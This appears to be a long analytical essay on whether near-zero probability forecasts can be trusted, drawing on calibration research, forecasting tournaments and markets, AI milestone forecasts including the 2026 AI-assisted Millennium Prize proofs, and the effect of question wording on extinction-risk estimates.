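Prospect theory is the best-known account of how small chances affect choices. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 72 people to choose between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 pounds. The two options are worth the same on average, but 72% chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain.

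Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people multiply the value of an outcome by a "decision weight", which for small probabilities is usually larger than the probability itself. This could help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later estimated a formula for the weights. For a gamble with a single prize, a probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

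| Stated probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 42% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the smallest probability in their experiment was 1%.

Kahneman and Tversky noted that people may either ignore a very unlikely outcome or give it far too much weight. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig confirm in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that people choose differently when they learn the odds by experience than when they read them. Those who learn by experience often act as if rare events were less likely than they are. One reason is that someone who tries a gamble 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 1%.

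A decision weight is different from a belief. The people who chose the gamble knew that their chance was one in 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky therefore distinguish overweighting a probability from overestimating it, although both can happen at once. Prospect theory may explain why a government spends too much on a 0.1% risk, or nothing at all, but it doesn't imply that a forecaster who believes 0.1% will write 1.4%. The theory is more relevant to market prices, which result from choices, and may partly explain longshot bias.

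### Estimating causes of death

To test beliefs, researchers need events whose true frequency they know. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the geometric mean of each group's estimates.

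| Cause | Actual deaths | Group told about car accidents | Group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Estimates went from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year in the first group and about 250 in the second. The starting number affected the estimates, since the group given the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

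The study doesn't show that people overestimate all probabilities below 1%. The United States had about 205 million people at the time, so even heart disease killed only 0.36% of them each year. All 41 causes of death had an annual probability below 1%, and people underestimated the most common by a factor of about 30. Their estimates were too close to the middle of the list, which depends on the causes included.

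Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought that people overestimated dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, because newspapers reported them often. Pachur (2024) tested this idea in *The perception of dramatic risks*, using the original data and two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. News coverage exaggerated dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the American data. Together, the three studies gave moderate evidence that drama made no difference to people's estimates. This weakens the argument that people must overestimate AI catastrophes because films and headlines make them vivid.

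### How random error affects low estimates

Estimates near zero can be too high on average even if nobody is biased. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and everyone's estimate would be off by two percentage points, half too high and half too low. Half the people answer 3%. The other half would answer −1%, but a probability can't be negative, so they answer 0%, and the average answer is 1.5%.

Errors raise the average more if they multiply or divide the odds. If an event has a 1% chance and people's odds are wrong by a factor of ten, half of them too high and half too low, half answer 9.2% and half answer 0.1%, so the average is 4.6%. The same errors cancel out for an event with a 50% chance, because the answers are 91% and 9%, which average 50%. A few careless people can also raise an average near zero. If 95 people answer 0.1% and five choose numbers at random between 0 and 100%, the mean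 will be about 2.6%, while the median stays at 0.1%.

Random error of this kind can't fully explain the estimates for botulism, because overestimates and underestimates by the same factor largely cancel in a geometric mean. People who knew little about a cause may have guessed a number that seemed typical of the list.

Random error can also make the same forecaster look biased in opposite directions, depending on whether events are grouped by their true chance or by her forecast, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 1% chance and another 1,000 each have a 10% chance. A forecaster can tell which group an event belongs to 80% of the time, and otherwise gives it the other group's probability. For the events with a true chance of 1%, her average forecast is 2.8%, which is too high. The 1,000 events that she puts at 1% include 200 with a true chance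 of 10%, so on average 2.8% of them happen, and her forecast for them is too low.

The causes-of-death study sorted events by their actual frequency, while a calibration check sorts them by forecast. A reader of a near-zero AI forecast knows the forecast but not the true chance, so calibration is the more relevant test.

### When forecasters are almost certain

Much of the best calibration data comes from the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made on 344 questions. On average, people gave a 65.4% chance to the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome occurred 63.3% of the time.

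The forecasters did worse when they were nearly certain. Outcomes that they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time, so the alternatives happened about twice as often as they expected. In 7.8% of forecasts (about 39,000), they gave an outcome a 100% chance, and they were right only 84% of the time. Most questions had two possible outcomes, so giving one a 100% chance usually meant ruling out the other, which then happened about 16% of the time. That is close to the 15% of "impossible" and "nearly impossible" events that happened in Tetlock's earlier study, although the forecasters in this project got regular feedback and some had training.

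Forecasts of 100% were wrong more often than forecasts of 95%, which suggests that many were gambles or mistakes. Extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players "swinging for the fences", who accept a greater risk of failure for the chance of a home run.

The 16% is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent forecasts, because everyone who was certain of the same wrong answer was wrong at once. Even if the forecasts were spread evenly over 344 independent questions, the 95% range would be about 12% to 20%. The real range is probably wider, since some questions must have attracted many more of these forecasts than others.

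These figures are for all the project's forecasters, and superforecasters were probably more accurate. In the rounding study by Friedman and colleagues, superforecasters' Brier scores got much worse when their lowest forecasts were rounded to about 7%. Changing a set of 1% forecasts to 7% worsens their Brier score only if fewer than 4% of the events happen, since 4% is halfway between the two. The events that superforecasters gave a 1% chance therefore probably happened less than 4% of the time, but the rate could have been 0.1% or 3%.

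Metaculus covers more subjects and longer periods. For questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, its community forecast averaged a Brier score of 0.126 over the life of each question, but 0.092 at resolution. Only eight questions by then had forecasts from five years before they resolved. A 1% forecast is much easier to get right a day before a deadline than five years before it, so a chart of final forecasts can make the lowest bin look more accurate than it would be for long-range questions.

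An average score also doesn't show how often events given a probability between 0 and 5% happened. We would need many questions to measure that with any precision. The table shows how uncertain the measured frequency would be if 2% of these events happened and the questions were independent.

| Forecasts of 0–5% | Events that happened | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.05% to 11% |
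| 200 | 4 | 0.5% to 5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |

If 2% of 200 questions resolved yes, the forecasts could still have been much too high or somewhat too low. Even 1,000 questions would give only an average for the bin, which could hide large errors in its lowest forecasts.

### Why tournaments have few rare events

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about how to forecast comes from questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. One reason is that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that wrote the questions for the Good Judgment Project, considered events with a chance below 10% or above 90% too easy and looked for more uncertain ones.

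Like Tetlock's earlier experts, these forecasters therefore had few absurd outcomes to reject, so the 16% failure rate is probably too high for unlikely events in general. That rate may be more relevant to AI capabilities, because people also tend to ask about milestones they consider uncertain.

Rare events are also hard to learn from. Karger gives the example of a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, where probably none will happen. By the rule of three, seeing none of about 300 independent events happen would count against a forecast of 1% for each, but it would give us almost no evidence about whether one in a million was a better forecast than one in a billion.

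### Language models as forecasters

Language models can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, which could eventually ease the shortage of data. So far, they do not err consistently in one direction. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were usually overconfident about events they considered likely, but fairly well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When asked to write a forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

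Results also vary by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave 150 questions to four models released in 2025. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For GPT-5, the gap was 9 percentage points in geopolitics and 26 in sport. Adding news articles reduced the gap in finance from 20 points to 14 but increased it in technology from 23 to 30.

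News can make an unlikely event seem probable. In Karkar and Chopra's study, a model forecast whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it answered No with 85% confidence, which was correct. After reading headlines about a possible increase, it answered Yes with 65% confidence.

Expected calibration error is a poor measure of forecasts near zero. If a model gives 1,000 events a 0.1% chance each and ten of them happen, its forecasts were too low by a factor of ten, but the calibration error is only 0.9 percentage points. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tested seven model versions on football matches, found no consistent bias across the whole range of probabilities. This is weak evidence about near-zero forecasts, because a win, draw or loss rarely has a chance below 5%.

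Developers often try to correct a model's forecasts using its past results. One common method raises the odds to a power, as extremizing does. A power of 1.5 lowers a 40% forecast only to 35% but a 1% forecast to 0.1%, so a power chosen on questions near 50% may not suit the lowest forecasts. Corrections can also fail on new kinds of questions. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard methods made calibration worse on 3,208 Kalshi questions, although the researchers' own method worked well.

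Some developers stop their bots from giving extreme forecasts. In a survey after Metaculus' autumn 2025 bot tournament, 38% of the winners said they did this, and they tended to score better than the other winners. On Metaculus' Baseline scale, entering 0.1% instead of 1% gains 1.3 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 332 if it does. The lower forecast therefore improves the average score only if such events happen less than about once in 250 cases, and a bot that sometimes misreads questions may not be that reliable. A minimum of 1% can improve the bot's score, but readers can then no longer tell which of its 1% forecasts would otherwise have been far lower.

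## How often have AI milestones rated very unlikely come about?

Nobody has collected enough near-zero forecasts about AI to say what share of them came true. The most careful evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the XPT's 38 resolved questions, four of which were about AI.

### Four surprises in the XPT

Three of the AI questions asked how well language models would score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. MATH contains problems from high-school competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages. The other question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

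| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Only the superforecasters' 2.3% is a near-zero forecast, so the XPT provides one example of a near-zero AI forecast that failed. The other results still matter because AI progress exceeded expectations on all four questions. Suppose that each figure is the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened, and that the questions were independent. A well-calibrated group would then see all four results land in the fastest 20% of its forecasts about once in 600 tries. For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, the same calculation gives about one in 28. The questions were correlated, so the real odds are less extreme for both groups.

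### How a date becomes a probability

The superforecasters answered the olympiad question with years. The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. To get the 2.3%, an analyst has to fit a curve to the superforecasters' answers, as with ESPAI's, and read off its height on the date the event happened.

Suppose a forecaster said in mid-2022 that the chance of a gold medal would reach 5% by the start of 2026, 25% by the start of 2030 and 50% by the start of 2035. The medal came in July 2025, slightly before her 5% date, so an analyst has to interpolate her forecast. Straight lines between the points, starting from 0% in mid-2022, give 4.3%. A lognormal curve, which rises slowly at first, passes almost exactly through the same three points but gives 3.3%.

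Those two numbers are close because the medal came near a date she had named. For a gold medal within the first year, much earlier than that date, the straight line gives 1.4% and the lognormal curve 0.06%, although both match everything she said. A very small probability taken from the end of a distribution may therefore reflect the analyst's choice of curve more than the forecaster's beliefs.

The same is true of forecasts of benchmark scores. If a forecaster gave a 5% chance of a score above 80% and the best model scored 88%, we know she gave a score that high less than a 5% chance, but we need the curve to work out how much less.

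### Earlier forecasts about mathematics

The XPT was not the first contest to underestimate MATH. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had forecasters on the site Hypermind predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. These were the results for the first year:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
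|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resisting manipulated images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected about 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model almost reached that score three years early.

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, which leave a 5% chance above the range and 5% below it. Across four benchmarks, that makes eight possible results that the forecasters rated at 5% each. On average, 0.4 of them should have happened, but two did. Eight is a small sample, but the count is fair because the contest fixed all eight before anyone knew the scores.

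Minerva's score came out just as the XPT was starting, so the tournament's participants could have taken the surprise into account. They still underestimated future scores on both MATH and MMLU.

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, gave probabilities that an AI system would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano's was about 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. The gold medal is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he considered it at least twice as likely as Christiano did. If no AI system had won gold by 2025, that would have been even weaker evidence for Christiano's view, favouring it by a factor of about 1.1 if Yudkowsky's forecast was 16%.

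In another, little-remembered near-zero forecast, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year, which only five human contestants had managed, but it didn't solve problem 3. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold by solving the first five problems, but neither solved the sixth. The 4% event therefore did not happen under Christiano's rule, though someone who remembered only the phrase "hardest problem" could easily record the forecast as a failure.

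### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, and AI solved two more in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

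Both results came much sooner than most people expected. OpenAI had started its system on all six open problems only a week before it announced the Navier–Stokes proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said its researcher Noam Brown (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that the central Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 just days before Alpöge's announcement. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

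A median date nine years away doesn't imply a near-zero forecast for this year. If the chance of a proof were the same every year and reached 50% after nine years, it would be about 7% in the first year and a little under 1% in any 40 days. But a forecaster who thought a proof in 2026 was impossible could give the same median. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

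Other forecasts gave a probability for a fixed deadline. LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For 2040, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives an expert median of 60%. Even the bottom quarter of experts were far from zero for that year, with a forecast of 30%, compared with 81% for the top quarter (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

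Forecasts on public sites were similar. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the combined forecast of 17 people was a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The question's range of dates began in 2030, so all earlier years were grouped together, with no separate figure for 2026. In November 2025, the forecast on another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), was 38%.

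Traders on Manifold, the play-money market, put the chance at 31% in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*. Two smaller Manifold markets, both titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, let people bet on the period in which it would happen. The price for 2025–2029 was 31% in one and 55% in the other. Each had only about 50 traders, and a gap of 24 percentage points between such similar markets suggests that their prices were imprecise.

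| Forecast | Probability | Criteria met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, by 2027 (one superforecaster) | 2% | No, and a Yes is almost impossible |
| LEAP, by 2030 (both medians) | about 20% | Not yet |
| LEAP, by 2040 (expert median) | 60% | Not yet |
| Metaculus, AI working independently, before 2030 | 26.5% | Not until a peer-reviewed journal publishes a proof |
| Metaculus, next problem solved by AI | 38% | Probably, if a checked proof is enough |
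| Manifold, before 2030 | 31% | Depends on what "formally accepted" means |

The 2% came from Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who is also one of LEAP's researchers. He noticed that LEAP would count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute did. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the question to resolve Yes by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave a probability near zero for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

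His 2% forecast will almost certainly prove right, although AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. It would have been a bad forecast if he had ignored the rules and considered only the mathematics. Counting it among experts' mistakes would therefore misrepresent what he predicted.

The result for 2030 is still open. A proof published by the end of 2028 could complete the two-year wait in time, but in Perelman's case Mayland counts seven years between publication and the Clay Mathematics Institute's announcement. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute acknowledges that a computer has verified the Riemann proof, but it still wants "rigorous human understanding" and praises the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. For LEAP, five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without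 AI.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof. Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reports that the proof solves the problem as the institute wrote it, but that some experts see this as a loophole. The two results also differ in how well they fit the word "independently" in the Metaculus question. OpenAI says a system of AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting before it went far ahead of him.

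The lowest forecast about the Riemann hypothesis came from an AI model, Claude. In an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, it gave a 0.05% chance that a comparable effort would produce a proof within 40 days, and called any answer above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, almost exactly 40 days. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. The exchange became known because it was funny, while nobody shares the many 0.05% forecasts Claude has probably made about things that didn't happen.

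### Low forecasts that were right

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule on the 38 questions. One reason was that many questions were about low-probability events, which did not occur.

Predicting no change means giving a probability of 0 to any yes-or-no milestone that nobody has reached. How well this forecast does depends on the scoring rule as well as the events. Suppose another forecaster gives 5% to every milestone on a list. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who always says 0 does better if fewer than 2.5% of the milestones happen. Under the log score, that forecaster receives an infinite penalty if even one happens.

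On the XPT's three AI benchmarks, a no-change rule would have done badly because scores rose a lot. It did well overall because many things outside AI stayed the same or changed slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts gave forecasts about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat extrapolating the trend.

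The climate questions show why it is risky to judge forecasters on the AI questions alone. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which put them closer to the truth on AI but further from it on green technology. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, but the results are consistent with specialists tending to expect fast progress in their own fields, whether or not it is coming. Across all their questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

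Metaculus has a longer record on AI, but we can learn little from it about near-zero forecasts. In 2023 its Brier score on resolved yes-or-no AI questions was about 0.207, much worse than its average across all subjects and only somewhat better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The questions may simply have been hard, so this score doesn't show that the forecasts were badly calibrated. Even a perfect forecaster expects a score of at least 0.21 on an event with a true probability between 30% and 70%.

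Correct near-zero forecasts add almost nothing to a Brier score, so a record with an average score this high cannot contain many of them. If they had made up half of the questions, the other half would have averaged about 0.41, far worse than guessing. The record therefore consists mostly of questions on which people were unsure or wrong.

Metaculus users also forecast dates and quantities in AI, and their ranges were too narrow on the questions where they did worst. That is a reason to be careful with probabilities taken from the tails of such forecasts. But almost any collection of someone's worst forecasts will contain ranges that were too narrow, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

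### The forecaster's dilemma

After the financial crisis of 2008 and the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, people judged forecasters by a single extreme event, without asking how often the same forecasters had been right when nothing happened. Newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted the crisis. The earthquake killed 309 people, and a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

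In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, an alarmist beat an ideal forecaster when the two were judged only on the highest outcomes. They call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If the public looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Always predicting a breakthrough is likewise worthwhile if people look at AI forecasts only after breakthroughs.

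In a hypothetical set of 100 AI milestones, three happen within the year. An enthusiast gives each of the 100 a 50% chance, and a sceptic gives each a 3% chance.

| Milestones counted | Enthusiast's Brier score | Sceptic's Brier score | Enthusiast's log score | Sceptic's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 3 that happened | 0.25 | 0.94 | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| All 100 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

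The sceptic was perfectly calibrated, but the enthusiast scored far better on the three surprises. Someone who read only about those three would conclude that the sceptic was a poor forecaster.

Lerch and colleagues explain the mistake as sorting cases by what happened instead of by what the forecaster said. A calibration check sorts by forecast and has a clear standard. If we collect only events that happened, there is no similar standard, because what a good forecaster should have said about them depends on how much anyone could have known. Ideal forecasters with limited information will have given low probabilities to some events that later occurred, and to more of them when the subject is harder to predict.

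Counting all 100 milestones would also expose a bad forecast. The sceptic's 3% was right because three happened, but if 15 had happened, it would have been much too low. Some scoring rules give extra weight to extreme outcomes and still reward honest forecasts, as long as they score every case. But Lerch and colleagues find theoretical reasons to think that the ordinary log score is better at telling two forecasts apart.

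The olympiad result is less subject to selection bias than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The XPT's organizers chose the olympiad question in 2022, and their review includes questions on which nothing surprising happened. People looked for old forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis only after it was proved, and would not have looked if it had remained unsolved.

### What a fair count would need

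To measure how often near-zero AI forecasts fail, a researcher would have to choose the forecasts before knowing the results. One way is to take every AI question that a tournament or platform opened in a given year, keep those with a forecast of 5% or less on a fixed date, such as one month after opening, and wait for all the deadlines to pass. Choosing the date in advance matters because forecasts usually move towards the right answer. Forecasters gave the olympiad gold a near-zero probability in 2022 but would not have done so the day before the announcement.

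Anyone counting these forecasts would also need a rule for dividing up time. Christiano's 8% covered four olympiads, which is about the same as giving each of them 2%. It could be counted as one 8% forecast of something that happened, or as four near-zero forecasts, three of them right and one wrong. Counting by month could turn the same opinion into dozens of correct near-zero forecasts. The expected number of gold medals is about 0.08 however we divide the time, so it is safer to compare the number of events that happened with the sum of the forecast probabilities than to count how many forecasts were right.

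This comparison can expose bad forecasts with far fewer cases than it takes to confirm good ones. Suppose there are 40 independent forecasts of 2%. Their probabilities add up to 0.8, so we would expect about one event or none. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four or more events would happen less than 1% of the time, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Seeing none would be much less informative, because that would happen 45% of the time with well-calibrated forecasts and even more often if the true chance were lower.

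Because the outcomes of AI questions are correlated, whoever does the counting could group related questions, so that the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs count as one surprise about AI's ability in mathematics. People will disagree about how to form the groups, so it would help to publish the count with and without grouping.

Each result should have two entries, one for whether the written criteria were met and one for whether AI could do what the question was meant to measure. Mayland's 2% for 2027 would be right by the first entry, but the second would count against anyone who gave 2% because they thought AI was too weak.

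### Questions that resolve by 2030

One XPT question that resolves in 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the odds in favour of the experts' view over the superforecasters' should rise by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, the odds should shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, so the question can't give their forecast much support.

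Forecasts of spending on AI may prove wrong sooner. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters put spending on the largest training run at $35 million and expected it to grow by 6.4–11% a year, which would bring it to between $57 million and $81 million after eight years. The research organisation Epoch started from $60 million and used growth rates of 34–91%, which would bring it to between about $620 million and $11 billion over the same period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A forecaster who expects spending to grow as slowly as the superforecasters did has a reason to give low probabilities to many AI milestones, although the spending forecasts are not themselves near-zero forecasts.

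LEAP will add more cases. Besides the Millennium question, its panelists have forecast AI's 2030 scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecasts for the hardest problems were low, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected AI to solve at least 60% of them. In Wave 8, panelists also forecast near-term results on the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The institute can score those forecasts well before 2030.

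Mowshowitz quotes a report that the price on a real-money prediction market for someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in the week after the Riemann proof. He thinks the old price was too low but the new one is an overreaction. If nobody settles the problem in time, the 5% should be counted as a near-zero forecast of something that didn't happen, alongside the forecasts of the olympiad gold.

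## How far can the wording of a question move a small probability?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, as they eventually can with a forecast about P versus NP, so it matters whether people would give roughly the same number if asked differently. In a survey that ran alongside the XPT, asking differently changed people's answers by a factor of more than half a million.

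### The XPT's survey of the public

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates it recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most came from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who summarized some of the results with the institute. The graduates answered some of the tournament's questions but did not explain their reasoning.

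In the first round, respondents answered in percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both numbers fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking superforecasters and experts.

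The institute then went back to the same people and showed them ten reference events with known probabilities. These included getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Event by 2100 | First round, percentages | Second round, 1 in X with examples | First answer divided by second |
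|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a drop of 13.6 in log odds, or about twice the distance from 50% to 0.1%. With a world population of 8 billion, the first probability means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. By comparison, months of debate in the XPT lowered the AI experts' median for extinction from AI only from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%.

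AI's share of the total risk hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first round and 50% in the second. The respondents may have had a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any danger is, although a ratio of medians need not match anyone's answers.

### Two changes at once

The second round had both a new answer format and a set of examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Separating them would take four versions of the question, and the institute used two:

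| | Percentages | 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | First round | Not used |
| Very unlikely examples | Not used | Second round |

Everyone also answered in percentages first, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they had more time to think.

Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about whether the 1-in-X format or the examples shown with it mattered more. One thought the format would have a large effect even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events like elections. Another expected the examples to matter more and suggested showing them as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the presidency. A third version of the question could keep the 1-in-X format but use more ordinary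 examples, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the answers stayed near 1 in 30 million, the format would be the main cause.

In one follow-up, the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples. Several people then chose the lowest number that was left, so the examples determined their answers. If the lowest example were 1 in 10 million, these people would seem to believe in a risk 33 times smaller than if it were 1 in 300,000. Karger did not say how many people did this, so it is unclear whether it explains the medians.

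### What the respondents may have meant

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A percentage format may work as an anchor even without an example, because people rarely see percentages below 1. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 30 million would have had to type 0.0000033%.

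Anchoring on a single number usually has a much smaller effect than this. In the causes-of-death study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, the first group's starting number was 50 times the second's, but its estimates for the six causes in the table above were only 1.2 to 4.3 times as high. People also still gave tiny answers in the percentage format, where the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%.

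Another possibility is that respondents only wanted to say "very low" and picked a number to express it. A probability of 2% looks very low on a percentage scale but enormous next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. This explanation fits the follow-up well, because people who kept choosing the lowest example may have had the same opinion throughout. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million should go into a cost-benefit calculation, because respondents didn't mean either as an estimate.

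The second answers could also be genuine corrections. Karger suspects that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. A respondent who learns the true risk from lightning can see that her 2% for AI was 6,000 times the lightning risk, and may decide that 2% was too high.

For extinction from all causes, the correction seems to have gone too far. According to Hadshar, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.0043% chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes alone. That is some 650 times the public's second median for all causes combined. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which also suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 13,000 over 78 years. There is no similar record of extinctions from AI, so this argument can't be used to show that 1 in 30 million is too low for that risk.

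The public's other answers fit the percentages better. Their median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. If they meant a 50% chance of extinction by then, with the same risk every year, the chance by 2100 would be about 11%. If the chance by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, it would take about 800 million years at the same yearly risk to reach 50%. But a reader of Williams's summary suggested that people may have imagined an extinction scenario and given its date, in which case we can learn little about their probabilities from the year.

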